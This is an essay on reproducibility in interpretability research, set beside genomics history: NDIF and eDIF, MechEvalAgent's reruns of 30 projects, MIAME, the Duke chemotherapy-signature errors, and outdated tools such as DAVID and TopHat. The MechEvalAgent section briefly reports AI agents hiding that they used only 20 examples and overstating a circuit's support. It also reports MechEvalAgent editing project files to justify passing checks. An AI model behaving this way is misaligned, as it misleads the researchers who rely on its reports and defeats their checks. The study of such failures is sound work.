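The model's calculation is a graph, meaning a network of values and operations, in which each operation takes in values and produces a new one. An experiment adds a small side branch to this graph. A "getter" copies a value from the model into the branch, and a "setter" puts a value from the branch back into the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can't, for example, use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

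Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The truth is the" and a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters:

1. Get the input to one part of layer 16.
2. Select three particular neurons at the last word of the prompt.
3. Set all three to 10.
4. Let the model finish, and save its output.

The model then continues with "lie". The graph for this experiment is a few short instructions, so it is easy to store or send, while the model stays where it is. NDIF inserts the instructions into the model's calculation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

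NDIF lets many people share one copy of a model because it permits only approved operations and gives nobody direct access to the model's parameters. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy. In the NDIF team's tests, activation patching through NDIF was faster than on a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more, and researchers no longer had to wait for a model to load.

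Like Galaxy, NDIF relies on grants. The US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for it, and it runs on DeltaAI, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

### A small European copy

NDIF's code is public, so others can set up their own service. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which ran on a single server and eight GPUs. Sixteen researchers in seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used it for about six weeks in May and June 2025. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took up five of the eight GPUs.

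Use grew to more than 700 requests a day by late June, and most requests succeeded. But downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes, and models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. The team also tried a university supercomputer, where time limits on each job made it hard to keep a model permanently available.

Users rated the ease of getting started at 4.2 out of 5. About half estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one user estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and all these figures would fit just six respondents, split three, two and one on time saved. The results are therefore encouraging but weak evidence. The pilot does show that a small university can run such a service, at least for a while. The pilot was part of a master's programme, and the team was still applying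 for grants when it ended.

### Neuronpedia, and what each service records

Neuronpedia, the website behind interp-engine, mainly hosts results. It began in 2023 as an online game in which players wrote and voted on labels for the neurons of GPT-2. It became a research platform for sparse autoencoders in 2024, and its developers open-sourced its code in 2025. Language models now write most of the labels. Each feature's page has a permanent address and shows the feature's label, the model that wrote the label, and the passages of text on which the feature is most active. A reader who doubts a label can type in a sentence and see whether the feature activates.

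These services record less than Galaxy does. Suppose a researcher tries the Eiffel Tower experiment on 150 pairs of landmarks, then runs it through NDIF on 50 others, brings the activations back to a laptop, and calculates an average there. The graph for that run contains the exact patch, but not the first 150 pairs or anything that happened on the laptop, which may include the choice between raw scores and probabilities. A Galaxy history would contain all of this if the researcher had done all the work in Galaxy and deleted nothing. A full record matters because, as Barez and colleagues complain, interpretability researchers may leave out the cases in which a method failed.

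Storage is also up to the researcher. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a graph can be saved and kept under version control, but they don't describe a history that is recorded automatically. The graph may no longer be the best thing to keep. The PyPI page for *nnsight* 0.8.4, released in November 2026, doesn't mention the graph and describes the experiment as ordinary Python code that runs in step with the model. In practice, the record is the researcher's script, plus any notes on the versions of the model and the software. The eDIF server kept detailed logs of its load and errors, which are useful to an administrator but not to the reader of a paper. A Neuronpedia page identifies where a feature came from but doesn't record how somebody later used the feature in an argument.

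Copying Galaxy outright would be hard. Galaxy works because most biologists use tools that somebody else has written, whereas interpretability researchers often invent a new intervention for each paper, which a menu of existing tools can't include. But some of their work is standard, such as activation patching, which was among the most used methods in the eDIF pilot and could be run from a web form. The pilot's users liked the idea of no-code tools, especially for students, but worried that hiding the details would make results less transparent and harder to reproduce. Galaxy has much the same problem when users leave its default settings unexamined.

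### Rerunning interpretability research

If researchers have to keep their own records, the obvious test is whether someone else can rerun the work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (February 2026) tried this on 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, using MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code. Ten of the projects were code repositories from published human research. AI agents had produced the other 20, half replicating known findings and half exploring open questions.

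MechEvalAgent reads a project's plan, code and report, checks whether they agree, and runs the code. A fresh session then repeats the experiment without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two sets of results, allowing a difference of 5%. Finally, an agent tests whether the finding holds on a new model or new data. Each check ends in a pass or a fail. Bai and colleagues ran the procedure three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

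More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the conclusions match the results. Code-quality checks failed 60% of the time on average. The most common coherence problem was the lack of adequate error bars or significance tests in all 20 AI-generated projects and four of the ten human ones.

The 90% figure suggests that nearly every project had some fault in its code, and that some of these faults were serious. It doesn't show that 90% of interpretability research can't be reproduced, because only a third of the projects were human work and one failure in one run was enough to count. The reproducibility category also includes a check for redundant code, which doesn't stop anyone from rerunning an experiment, and human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent on that check only 30–40% of the time. Human-written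 repositories passed 78.9% of all checks on average, slightly more than the AI-generated projects at about 75%.

The individual cases give a better idea of what goes wrong:

- A published repository on erasing concepts from language models had no code for two sets of experiments in the paper.
- A published repository on how models track characters' beliefs contained a notebook that would not open, because its file was missing closing brackets.
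- An AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms. The rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not mentioned it.
- Another AI agent wrote that its results "strongly supports" a proposed circuit. On its own, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right answer, which means that it slightly preferred the wrong one.

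To test these verdicts, three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, with one author assigned to each project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of checks. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they found, and 51 more that they had missed. When it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%. It took about an hour to check a human-written repository, compared with 3.35 hours for a person. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so the team restricted its access to them.

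A record like Galaxy's would have helped with several of these faults. If the concept-erasing team had published a complete history, readers could have traced each result to the step that produced it, and a result with no such step would have stood out. The cut to 20 examples would have appeared as a setting. A record would not have helped with the −4.2% circuit, because that number was already in the project's output when the agent wrote its conclusion.

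## Microarray reporting rules and the Duke cancer-signature affair

A complete record of an analysis helps outsiders only if the researchers publish it, and in 2001 most biologists who used microarrays published very little of theirs. They usually put the data on their own websites in whatever format they liked, often without describing the samples. Even readers who found the numbers had trouble comparing them, because microarrays do not measure expression in natural units. Most laboratories reported only how far a gene's reading differed from that of a reference sample, and they rarely used the same reference.

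The Microarray Gene Expression Data Society, a grass-roots group of researchers, responded by publishing a reporting standard called MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment) in December 2001.

### What MIAME required and who enforced it

MIAME required authors to describe six things:

- the design of the experiment, including which sample went on which chip
- the chip, including the DNA fragment at each spot
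- the samples: organism, tissue, treatment and preparation
- the laboratory conditions under which the samples bound to the chips
- the measurements, from the scanned images to the final table of expression values, with the calculations in between
- the method of correcting the readings so that samples were comparable

The society wanted other groups to be able to interpret the data and verify the conclusions. It specified the content of a report but not the format, and it let laboratories choose their own software and methods. It meant MIAME as an informal guide for cooperative researchers and did not try to close every loophole. Most members wanted authors to supply the original scanned images, but a considerable minority did not.

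Journals then made the guide mandatory. In 2002 the society sent them an open letter with a checklist for authors, and according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, the society persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require MIAME that year. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would also require it, except for papers that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for closer study. That journal preferred to be less strict about putting the data in a public archive.

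By 2004 most major journals required MIAME, but much of the data was still on authors' websites. Ball, Brazma and colleagues therefore asked journals to publish a microarray paper only if its data was in one of three public archives: GEO in the United States, ArrayExpress in Europe or CIBEX in Japan (*Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, 2004). The society had not asked for this in 2001 because the archives were new and submitting data to them was a considerable burden.

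The archives now do much of the routine enforcement. According to NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*, GEO's submission procedure follows the MIAME checklist, so anyone who provides everything it requests will comply. *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009) reports that by 2009 most scientific journals had adopted MIAME and other fields had copied it for their own instruments. The society, later called the FGED Society, has since closed, but MIAME is still in use, probably because GEO's staff built the checklist into a service that researchers have to use anyway.

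### What MIAME left out

MIAME covers the steps from the chip to a clean table of expression values, but it does not require the code used to draw conclusions from that table. A group might claim, for example, that 50 genes predict whether a patient will respond to a drug. To check this, a reader needs to know which patients the group left out, how it chose the 50 genes and how it combined them. A paper could comply with MIAME and still be vague about all of this.

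The rules also let authors choose which results to present. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* reanalysed six studies of this nerve and muscle disease and listed the top ten genes from each analysis. The original papers had named only four of those genes in their main findings, and some had not published a list showing which genes differed in activity and by how much.

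Many researchers did not even meet MIAME's requirements. *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* searched GEO and ArrayExpress in February 2014 for the data behind 48 studies. Eight studies had both raw and processed data there, three had only processed data, and 37 had neither. Most of the 48 also lacked information about how the researchers had corrected the readings.

A more direct test is to try to repeat published analyses. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) cites a survey by Ioannidis and colleagues of 18 papers from *Nature Genetics*. Ten were impossible to reproduce even in principle, although the journal then required authors to deposit all raw data. The sample is small and comes from one journal, but that journal had one of the stricter policies.

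A comparison from psychology shows that missing data cannot be the whole explanation. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* repeated the main calculations in 35 articles whose authors had shared usable data. Only 31% of the articles could be reproduced without the original authors' help. Another 31% could be reproduced after the authors, who were mostly prompt and helpful, supplied explanations and some extra data and code that they had not published.

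### The Duke signatures

In late 2006 a group at Duke University under Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins announced a way to choose chemotherapy drugs with microarrays. It relied on the NCI60, a standard panel of 60 cell lines, which are populations of tumour cells that laboratories keep growing. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the cell lines that are most sensitive to a drug and those that are most resistant.
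2. Find the genes whose expression differs most between the two groups. These are the drug's "signature".
3. Fit a model to these genes and use it to predict whether a patient's tumour will respond.

Public data show how the NCI60 lines react to every chemotherapy drug in use, so in theory the group could produce a signature for almost any of them. *Discover* magazine named the work one of the top six genetics stories of 2006, and by August 2009 other researchers had cited it in 212 papers.

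Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce it. According to the National Academies, they first approached Potti and Nevins with questions on November 8, 2006, which was 17 days after the paper appeared online.

For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke group eventually posted a table with 144 columns of unnamed samples and 8,958 rows of unnamed genes. Baggerly and Coombes matched every row to the public NCI60 data, which revealed the 22 cell lines that the group had used. One of these is NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant". Adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin, yet the table listed this cell line as sensitive because the group had swapped the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels.

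The test data had a similar problem. They came from 122 leukaemia samples in GEO. The researchers who collected the samples had classed 94 as sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 as resistant, but the Duke paper listed 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. If a signature's labels are reversed, the more accurate it is, the more consistently it selects patients whom the drug will not help.

Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. Potti and Nevins replied in 2007 that the labels were accurate and the approach was "reproducible and robust". In 2008 they published a correction that acknowledged the duplicates and replaced the table with a list of 95 samples. This list also had 15 duplicates, six of which appeared under both labels.

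In the cisplatin signature, almost every gene on the published list was one row away from the gene that the Duke group's software had selected. Baggerly and Coombes shifted the list by a row, reran the software, and matched 41 of the 45 entries. The other four included ERCC1 and ERCC4, DNA repair genes that the group had singled out as evidence that the signature made biological sense. Two of the four were not on the type of chip that had supplied the data.

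The group used three different formulas in different places to predict the response to drug combinations, and stated none of them in its methods. To score a combination of four drugs, it added the predicted probabilities that a tumour was sensitive to each drug and subtracted their product. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the score is 2 − 0.0625 = 1.94, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The group rescaled these impossible values to lie between 0 and 1. If the four drugs act independently, the correct probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94.

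A paper on another drug, temozolomide, contained a figure that belonged to cisplatin. Baggerly and Coombes also compared what the group had published about each drug at different times, and found that the labels had been reversed at least once for every drug they could check more than once. When they ran the method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

### Three trials and four years

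By then Duke doctors were using the signatures to choose treatments in clinical trials. One trial assigned lung cancer patients to either cisplatin or pemetrexed. The labels for pemetrexed were reversed, so if the method had worked at all, it could have steered patients towards the wrong drug. Three trials used Duke tests, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). Two ended on November 4, 2010, and the third on February 3, 2011. Four years had passed since Baggerly and Coombes first raised their concerns. The US National Cancer Institute later asked the Institute of Medicine to recommend how researchers should check such tests before using them on patients.

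Most of the raw data had been public throughout. The NCI60 measurements were online and the leukaemia samples were in GEO, with the correct classifications available from the original study. Baggerly and Coombes could not have found the errors without this information. They also read the dates in archived chip files and found that one study had measured all the samples from one treatment group first, then all the samples from the other group on a different scanner.

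What the Duke group had not published was the connection between the public data and its results. Simple disclosures would have exposed most of the errors:

| Error | Disclosure that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive and resistant cell lines swapped | The name of each cell line beside its label |
| Duplicate samples, some with both labels | A list of GEO sample numbers |
| Gene names one row off | Expression values with the gene names attached |
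| Genes that the software never selected | The script that produced the list |
| Three formulas for drug combinations | The script that calculated the scores |
| A figure from the wrong drug | The script that drew the figure |

MIAME covers little of this. It was mainly a standard for people who run microarrays, and the Duke group had reused data from other people's experiments. The original leukaemia study could have complied fully with MIAME without affecting what happened to its labels later.

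Baggerly and Coombes concluded that journals and funders would have to require complete scripts as well as data. Their own group began writing most of its reports in Sweave, which mixes text with R code so that anyone can regenerate the whole report. It also started recording software versions and labeling samples with names instead of 0 and 1. The Duke errors mostly arose when someone separated numbers from their labels, a mistake that Bioconductor's exprSet was designed to prevent.

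A script would have let critics look up the labels instead of inferring them from thousands of unnamed rows, and the Duke group would have found it harder to insist that the labels were correct. It would not have prevented the errors, since code with swapped labels still runs. Finding the errors also depended on luck, because nobody had the job of checking the signatures. Baggerly and Coombes checked them only because their colleagues wanted to use them.

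### Continuous review in interpretability

Researchers who study open language models have an advantage over Baggerly and Coombes, because anyone can download the model. But they cannot tell from the model alone which prompts another researcher used, which ones that researcher dropped, or how they scored the answers. Three groups of interpretability researchers have proposed ways to make this information public.

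Lan and colleagues, who cite MIAME as a precedent, base their argument on two peer-reviewed papers about group operations that contradicted each other until a third reconciled them. Peer review was unlikely to catch the conflict because reviewers judge one paper at a time. A list of required disclosures would not have settled which account was right, but it might have shown sooner where the methods differed.

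Lan and colleagues therefore want review to continue in public after publication. They propose a website where researchers post criticisms, failed replications and small follow-up results, and debate proposed guidelines with links to the evidence. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums and chat servers. For example, someone retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit with a stricter method and reported that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but the report is a comment on the forum LessWrong, so a newcomer who read only the paper would not know about it.

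The most useful part of the proposal may be a tool that records which claims depend on which others. If an assumption proves false, the site would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people who follow them. Genomics has mostly lacked such a system. The Duke group's 2008 correction appeared in a journal, and readers had to work out for themselves which later papers it affected.

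The site does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues admit it would need many active users. They hope researchers will write reviews to build a public portfolio, as programmers do on GitHub. That may motivate some, but checking other people's results has rarely earned anyone much credit.

Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit. A model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors rerun the experiment and reproduce the results. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose (the figures are invented) that a patch changes the model's probabilities like this:

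| | "Urgent" | "Non-urgent" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| After the patch | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The patch has not affected the model's choice between "urgent" and "non-urgent". The probability of "urgent" has doubled, which looks like a strong effect, but it is still exactly twice that of "non-urgent". The auditors reject the claim, which they can do only because they have the prompts, the code and the exact model version, and know which measure the researchers used.

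### Causal claims without stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) discuss a different omission in *Position*. Interpretability researchers often say that a component causes a behaviour, but this conclusion follows from an experiment only under certain conditions, which Lin and Liu call identification assumptions. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a patch might shift the answer towards "Paris" by switching on a route through the model that normally does nothing. The measured effect would be real, but the model would not ordinarily produce the answer that way.

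Something similar has happened in interpretability. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour as expected even when the model does not depend on that direction. In 2025 Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This casts doubt on the assumption that an SAE finds the model's own basic units. According to Lin and Liu, the best-known SAE papers had relied on that assumption without stating it.

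To see how common the problem is, Lin and Liu chose 10 prominent papers to cover four kinds of method, and one coder read them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim, without stating what else would have to be true. Three more partly did this. The other two kept the score separate from the causal claim, and both were written to criticise existing methods.

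Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. They again report that no paper had a dedicated section, but this adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would not normally show whether a paper has such a section. The audit of 10 papers is therefore better evidence for missing sections, although it is not an estimate for the whole field. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper stated its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

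The remedy comes from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect normally state what they are assuming. Economists still argue about causes, but they can argue about specific assumptions. Lin and Liu want authors in interpretability to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions, with the evidence for each.
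4. Test each main assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

They recommend that the major machine learning conferences add these to their submission checklists. The conferences could then require authors to comply with them, as journals did with MIAME.

### Five dimensions and a formula for stability

Barez and colleagues go further and propose what to measure. Their five dimensions are:

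- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether a method's importance scores match the effects of actually changing the components.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.
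- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people to predict or repair what the model does.

They want researchers to report all five, including the unfavourable results, and to compare each method with simple alternatives.

A random seed is the starting number for the random choices in a computation. Training an SAE twice with different seeds can produce different features, so a result from one run may be an accident. To measure this, researchers run the method K times and calculate

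stability = [1 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set of features or components found in run i, and Align measures how similar two sets are. The formula averages the similarity between pairs of runs. With three runs whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, it counts each pair twice and gives 4.2 / 6 = 0.7.

The result depends on the choice of Align. For SAEs, one option is to match features one-to-one across two runs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. For circuits, researchers might use the share of components that two runs have in common. Both are reasonable, but a stability of 0.7 on one measure is not comparable with 0.7 on the other.

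A stable result can also be wrong. If the Duke group had repeated its analysis with ten random seeds and the same swapped labels, it could have obtained the same wrong answer ten times.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones, that any threshold for success may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could cost too much for large studies. Human interpretability is especially expensive to test because it requires experiments with people.

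### A disclosure sheet for one circuit

These proposals fit together fairly easily. Suppose that researchers claim to have found the circuit that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They have identified 12 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. As before, they measure the model's score for the right city minus its score for another city. The average gap is 4 in the full model. It falls to 1 when they disable the circuit and is 2.8 when they disable everything else. Using the definitions from Barez and colleagues,

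necessity = 1 − (gap without the circuit / full gap) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

sufficiency = gap with only the circuit / full gap = 2.8/4 = 0.70

The researchers could then fill in a sheet like the one below. Its assumptions are adapted from Lin and Liu's list for the GPT-2 circuit mentioned earlier, and all the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Causal: these 12 heads carry the landmark's identity and turn it into a city |
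| Method | Activation patching |
| Model and software | Exact model version, library version and loading settings |
| Prompts | 200 pairs of landmarks, in a file that gives the correct city for each; 20 pairs dropped because the full model answered wrongly |
| Measure | Difference in raw scores; results in probabilities attached |
| How heads were disabled | Activations replaced with their average over all prompts |
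| Necessity | 0.75, compared with 0.05 for 12 random heads |
| Sufficiency | 0.70 |
| Stability | 0.70 over three searches, measured by shared heads |
| Assumption 1: no important part of the computation lies outside the circuit | Tested; the sufficiency score counts against it |
| Assumption 2: patching does not switch on an idle route | Not tested; an equal shift from patching an unrelated direction would count against it |
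| Assumption 3: the score gap captures the behaviour | Partly tested, with reworded prompts |
| If assumption 2 fails | The heads can produce the answer, but the model may not normally use them |
| Code | One command that regenerates every figure above |

Once the researchers record a sufficiency of 0.70 on the sheet, they can no longer write that they have found "the" circuit, only one that accounts for about 70% of the effect on this measure.

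The line about disabling heads matters because the method used can change the necessity score a great deal. If the researchers had replaced the activations with those from the Colosseum prompt, the model might have ranked "Rome" higher, with a gap of −2. Necessity would then be 1 − (−2/4) = 1.5, which a reader could not interpret without knowing about the replacement.

The file of prompts is the best protection against an error like the one at Duke. If someone swapped the correct cities in half of the pairs, the gaps would partly cancel and a real circuit might seem to do nothing. Anyone who opened the file could spot the mistake, because it would contain entries such as "Eiffel Tower, Rome".

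### Would a checklist create false confidence?

Some researchers will object that interpretability is too young for standards or changes too quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, and that early drafts would at least show where people disagree. MIAME supports their first point, since the society wrote its six elements for microarrays and NCBI now applies nearly the same ones to RNA sequencing.

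A harder objection is that passing a checklist will make a study look more reliable than it is. Lan and colleagues also warn of "a false sense of rigor". They answer that a checklist should be only one of many considerations in judging a study, that guidelines should help researchers without becoming doctrine, and that nobody should trust an auditing system until it has been tested in practice. Lin and Liu anticipate that authors may paste in standard paragraphs, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from token ones.

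Both answers rely on busy reviewers reading carefully, and the history of MIAME is not encouraging. An editor can easily confirm that a paper has an archive number, but checking whether the analysis is right takes far longer. Lin and Liu's own audit has this weakness, since it gives a paper the top grade for disclosure if it has a dedicated section on assumptions, regardless of the section's quality.

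The objection applies much more to some lines of the sheet than to others. Anyone can write "we assume that patching does not switch on an idle route" without thinking about it. A file of 200 labelled prompts and a command that is supposed to print 0.70 are harder to fake, because a reader can open the file and run the command. MIAME did not make anyone responsible for this checking. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do it, with people reviewing their work, and MechEvalAgent already does part of it.

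## Outdated tools and default settings that stayed in use

A command that regenerates every figure in a paper also preserves the paper's choice of tools, including any their developers have abandoned. Entrenchment is the continued use of a tool, setting or standard after better ones exist, because switching is difficult. Genomics has several well-known cases, with different causes.

### DAVID and its 2010 annotations

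A gene expression study often ends with a list of a few hundred genes, which is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers run an enrichment analysis to test whether the list contains more genes from a known group, such as the genes for DNA repair, than expected by chance. The groups come from annotation databases, which record what each gene does. Curators constantly add new findings to these databases, so an old copy lacks the findings added since it was made.

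DAVID, a free website for enrichment analysis, had 81,400 citations by April 2026. In *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (2016), Wadi and colleagues surveyed about 3,900 publications and found that 67% referenced outdated software, chiefly DAVID, whose annotations dated from 2010. The outdated software captured only 26% of the processes and pathways that current resources identified. The affected papers will mostly have missed results rather than reported wrong ones.

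Wadi and colleagues posted a preprint in April 2016, and DAVID 6.8 appeared in May with a completely rebuilt database. Rebuilding a database takes longer than a month, so the preprint is very unlikely to have prompted the work. Users had waited a long time for the update, judging by a forum thread titled *Finally the much awaited DAVID update has taken place*. But the 2010 version stayed online alongside the new one until October 2020, according to DAVID's update log, and the next new database did not appear until December 2021. Since then DAVID has released new versions at least twice a year, most recently in May 2026. Some of the contents can no longer be updated. The late 2023 version still contained DAVID's 2014 copy of BioCarta, a collection of pathways, and some expression data from 2006.

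Users could easily miss how old the annotations were. *Gene expression studies of a human monocyte cell line* describes a DAVID analysis run on May 21, 2014, when DAVID was still using its 2010 copy of the Gene Ontology, the main source of annotations. Its authors gave the date of the run and warned that the Gene Ontology changes daily, so a later run might give slightly different results. But a run a year later would have used the same annotations, and a run after the 2016 update could have differed a lot.

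*GOATOOLS* reports that the same gene lists produced 390 significant terms in the old version of DAVID and 1,617 in the new one. The new version's terms were also more specific. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) repeated enrichment analyses for gene lists from 104 disease analyses, using versions of the Gene Ontology spanning more than a decade. The early and recent versions often gave different results.

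### One gene list, three answers

Suppose (all the figures here are invented) that a study of 20,000 genes produces a list of 200, and a researcher tests the list for DNA repair. The probability that at least x DNA repair genes land on the list by chance is

P = Σ C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n), summed over all k ≥ x

N is the number of genes in the study, n is the length of the list, and K is the number of genes annotated as DNA repair. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the researcher tests 50 pathways, a simple correction is to multiply each P by 50 and accept only results where the product is below 0.05.

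| | Old annotation | New annotation | New annotation, active genes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes in the comparison (N) | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| DNA repair genes (K) | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected on the list by chance | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Found on the list (x) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| P | 0.089 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| After correction | 1 (the maximum) | 0.025 | 0.75 |

Using the old annotation, the researcher concludes that DNA repair is unrelated to the result. In the new annotation, curators have added 50 genes to the pathway. Four of them were already on the list, so DNA repair now counts as a finding.

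The last column changes a different choice, the set of genes used for comparison. Suppose this tissue uses only 10,000 genes, including the whole list and all 100 DNA repair genes. The genes it doesn't use are silent and could never have reached the list, so they don't belong in the comparison. Without them, six hits are much less surprising and the finding disappears.

Enrichment tools commonly compare a list of genes with the whole genome unless the user supplies a better comparison set. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* examined 235 analyses in 186 articles from 2019. Of the analyses that used this kind of test, 95% either lacked an appropriate comparison set or did not describe one. Many researchers who switched to current annotations therefore probably still used a questionable default comparison set.

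### TopHat after its successor

TopHat matches RNA reads to the reference genome. This is difficult because a cell cuts sections out of its RNA and joins the remaining pieces, so parts of one read can match distant places in the genome. Lior Pachter and colleagues conceived the program in 2008. Its website later carried a notice that TopHat had entered "a low maintenance, low support stage" because HISAT2 did the same job more accurately and much more efficiently. NIH's *tophat on Biowulf* repeats the notice for users of the agency's computing cluster.

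In October 2017, GTEx, a large US project that measures gene expression across the human body, published an analysis of more than 40 tissue types. The analysis used version 1.4 of the program TopHat, which dated from 2012. That December, Pachter wrote on Twitter, "Please stop using Tophat," according to Offord's *Scientists Continue to Use Outdated Methods*. Pachter complained that the program had more citations in 2017 than in 2016.

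Citation counts overstate how many people use a tool, though. *A comprehensive workflow for optimizing RNA-seq data analysis* (2024) cites TopHat as a commonly used program, then notes that nobody maintains it and chooses three others. A citation count includes this paper along with those that relied on TopHat.

### GRCh37 and the cost of new coordinates

GRCh38 came out in December 2013 to replace GRCh37, the 2009 version of the human reference genome. GRCh38 fills gaps and corrects errors, which shifted most positions. A well-known cancer mutation in the gene BRAF is at position 140,453,136 of chromosome 7 in GRCh37 and at 140,753,336 in GRCh38. Someone who looks up a position from one version in the other will usually land on an unrelated stretch of DNA and get no error message.

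A laboratory that switches therefore has to convert or reprocess its old results, and a clinical laboratory also has to revalidate its tests. A laboratory's timing also depends on when the databases it uses switch. Many laboratories consult gnomAD, a database of genetic variation in the general population, to judge whether a variant is too common to cause a rare disease. Its large collection of protein-coding sequences was natively available only in GRCh37 coordinates until November 2023.

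New products also used the old version. Illumina launched its EPIC chip, which measures chemical marks on DNA, in 2016, more than two years after GRCh38 was released. The example code in *Update your gene names when doing pathway analysis of array data!* (2023) still loads a Bioconductor annotation package for that chip. The package's name includes "hg19", another term for GRCh37. The post recommends updating the gene names because some have changed since the chip came out, but this leaves the coordinates unchanged.

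### Seurat and Scanpy at default settings

Results can also depend on which current, well-maintained tool a researcher uses. Seurat, written in R, and Scanpy, written in Python, are the most popular packages for single-cell data. Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024), including Pachter, compared them in *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*. The packages gave considerably different results, although many people assume they do much the same thing. The differences were about as large as those caused by keeping less than 5% of the reads or less than 20% of the cells. Different versions of the same package could also give different results, especially about which genes differ between groups of cells.

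For example, a gene's expression might be 0 and 8 in the two cells of group A, and 2 in both cells of group B. How much higher is it in A?

| Software | Default calculation | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Scanpy | Average the logarithms of (expression + 1), then convert back: 2 against 2 | 1.0 |
| Seurat 4 | Average the expression, then add 1: 5 against 3 | 1.67 |
| Seurat 5 | Add 1 to the total, then divide by the number of cells: 4.5 against 2.5 | 1.8 |

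None of these formulas is a mistake. Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of the one very active cell, and adding 1 prevents division by zero. But a researcher who keeps only genes with a ratio above 1.7 would report this gene only after a routine update from Seurat 4 to Seurat 5. Most users got their formula by default when they chose R or Python, often because their laboratory already used it.

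### Why people keep old tools

The effort of switching probably explains most of the delay in replacing GRCh37, and that effort grows with the amount of finished work. *TopHat-Recondition* describes a fault in every version of TopHat up to 2.1.1, which saved unmatched reads in files that other common programs could not process. A search of two public archives found 485 datasets that mentioned TopHat, and the true number was assumed to be much higher. Because so much data already existed in the faulty format, the paper presents a program to repair the files, which would have been useful even if TopHat's developers had fixed the fault immediately.

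Comparability with earlier results is a better reason to delay switching programs. GTEx, for example, collected samples for years, and if it had processed the later ones with a new program, differences between programs could have looked like differences between tissues. It had to either keep the old program or rerun everything, and it eventually reprocessed its samples with another program, STAR.

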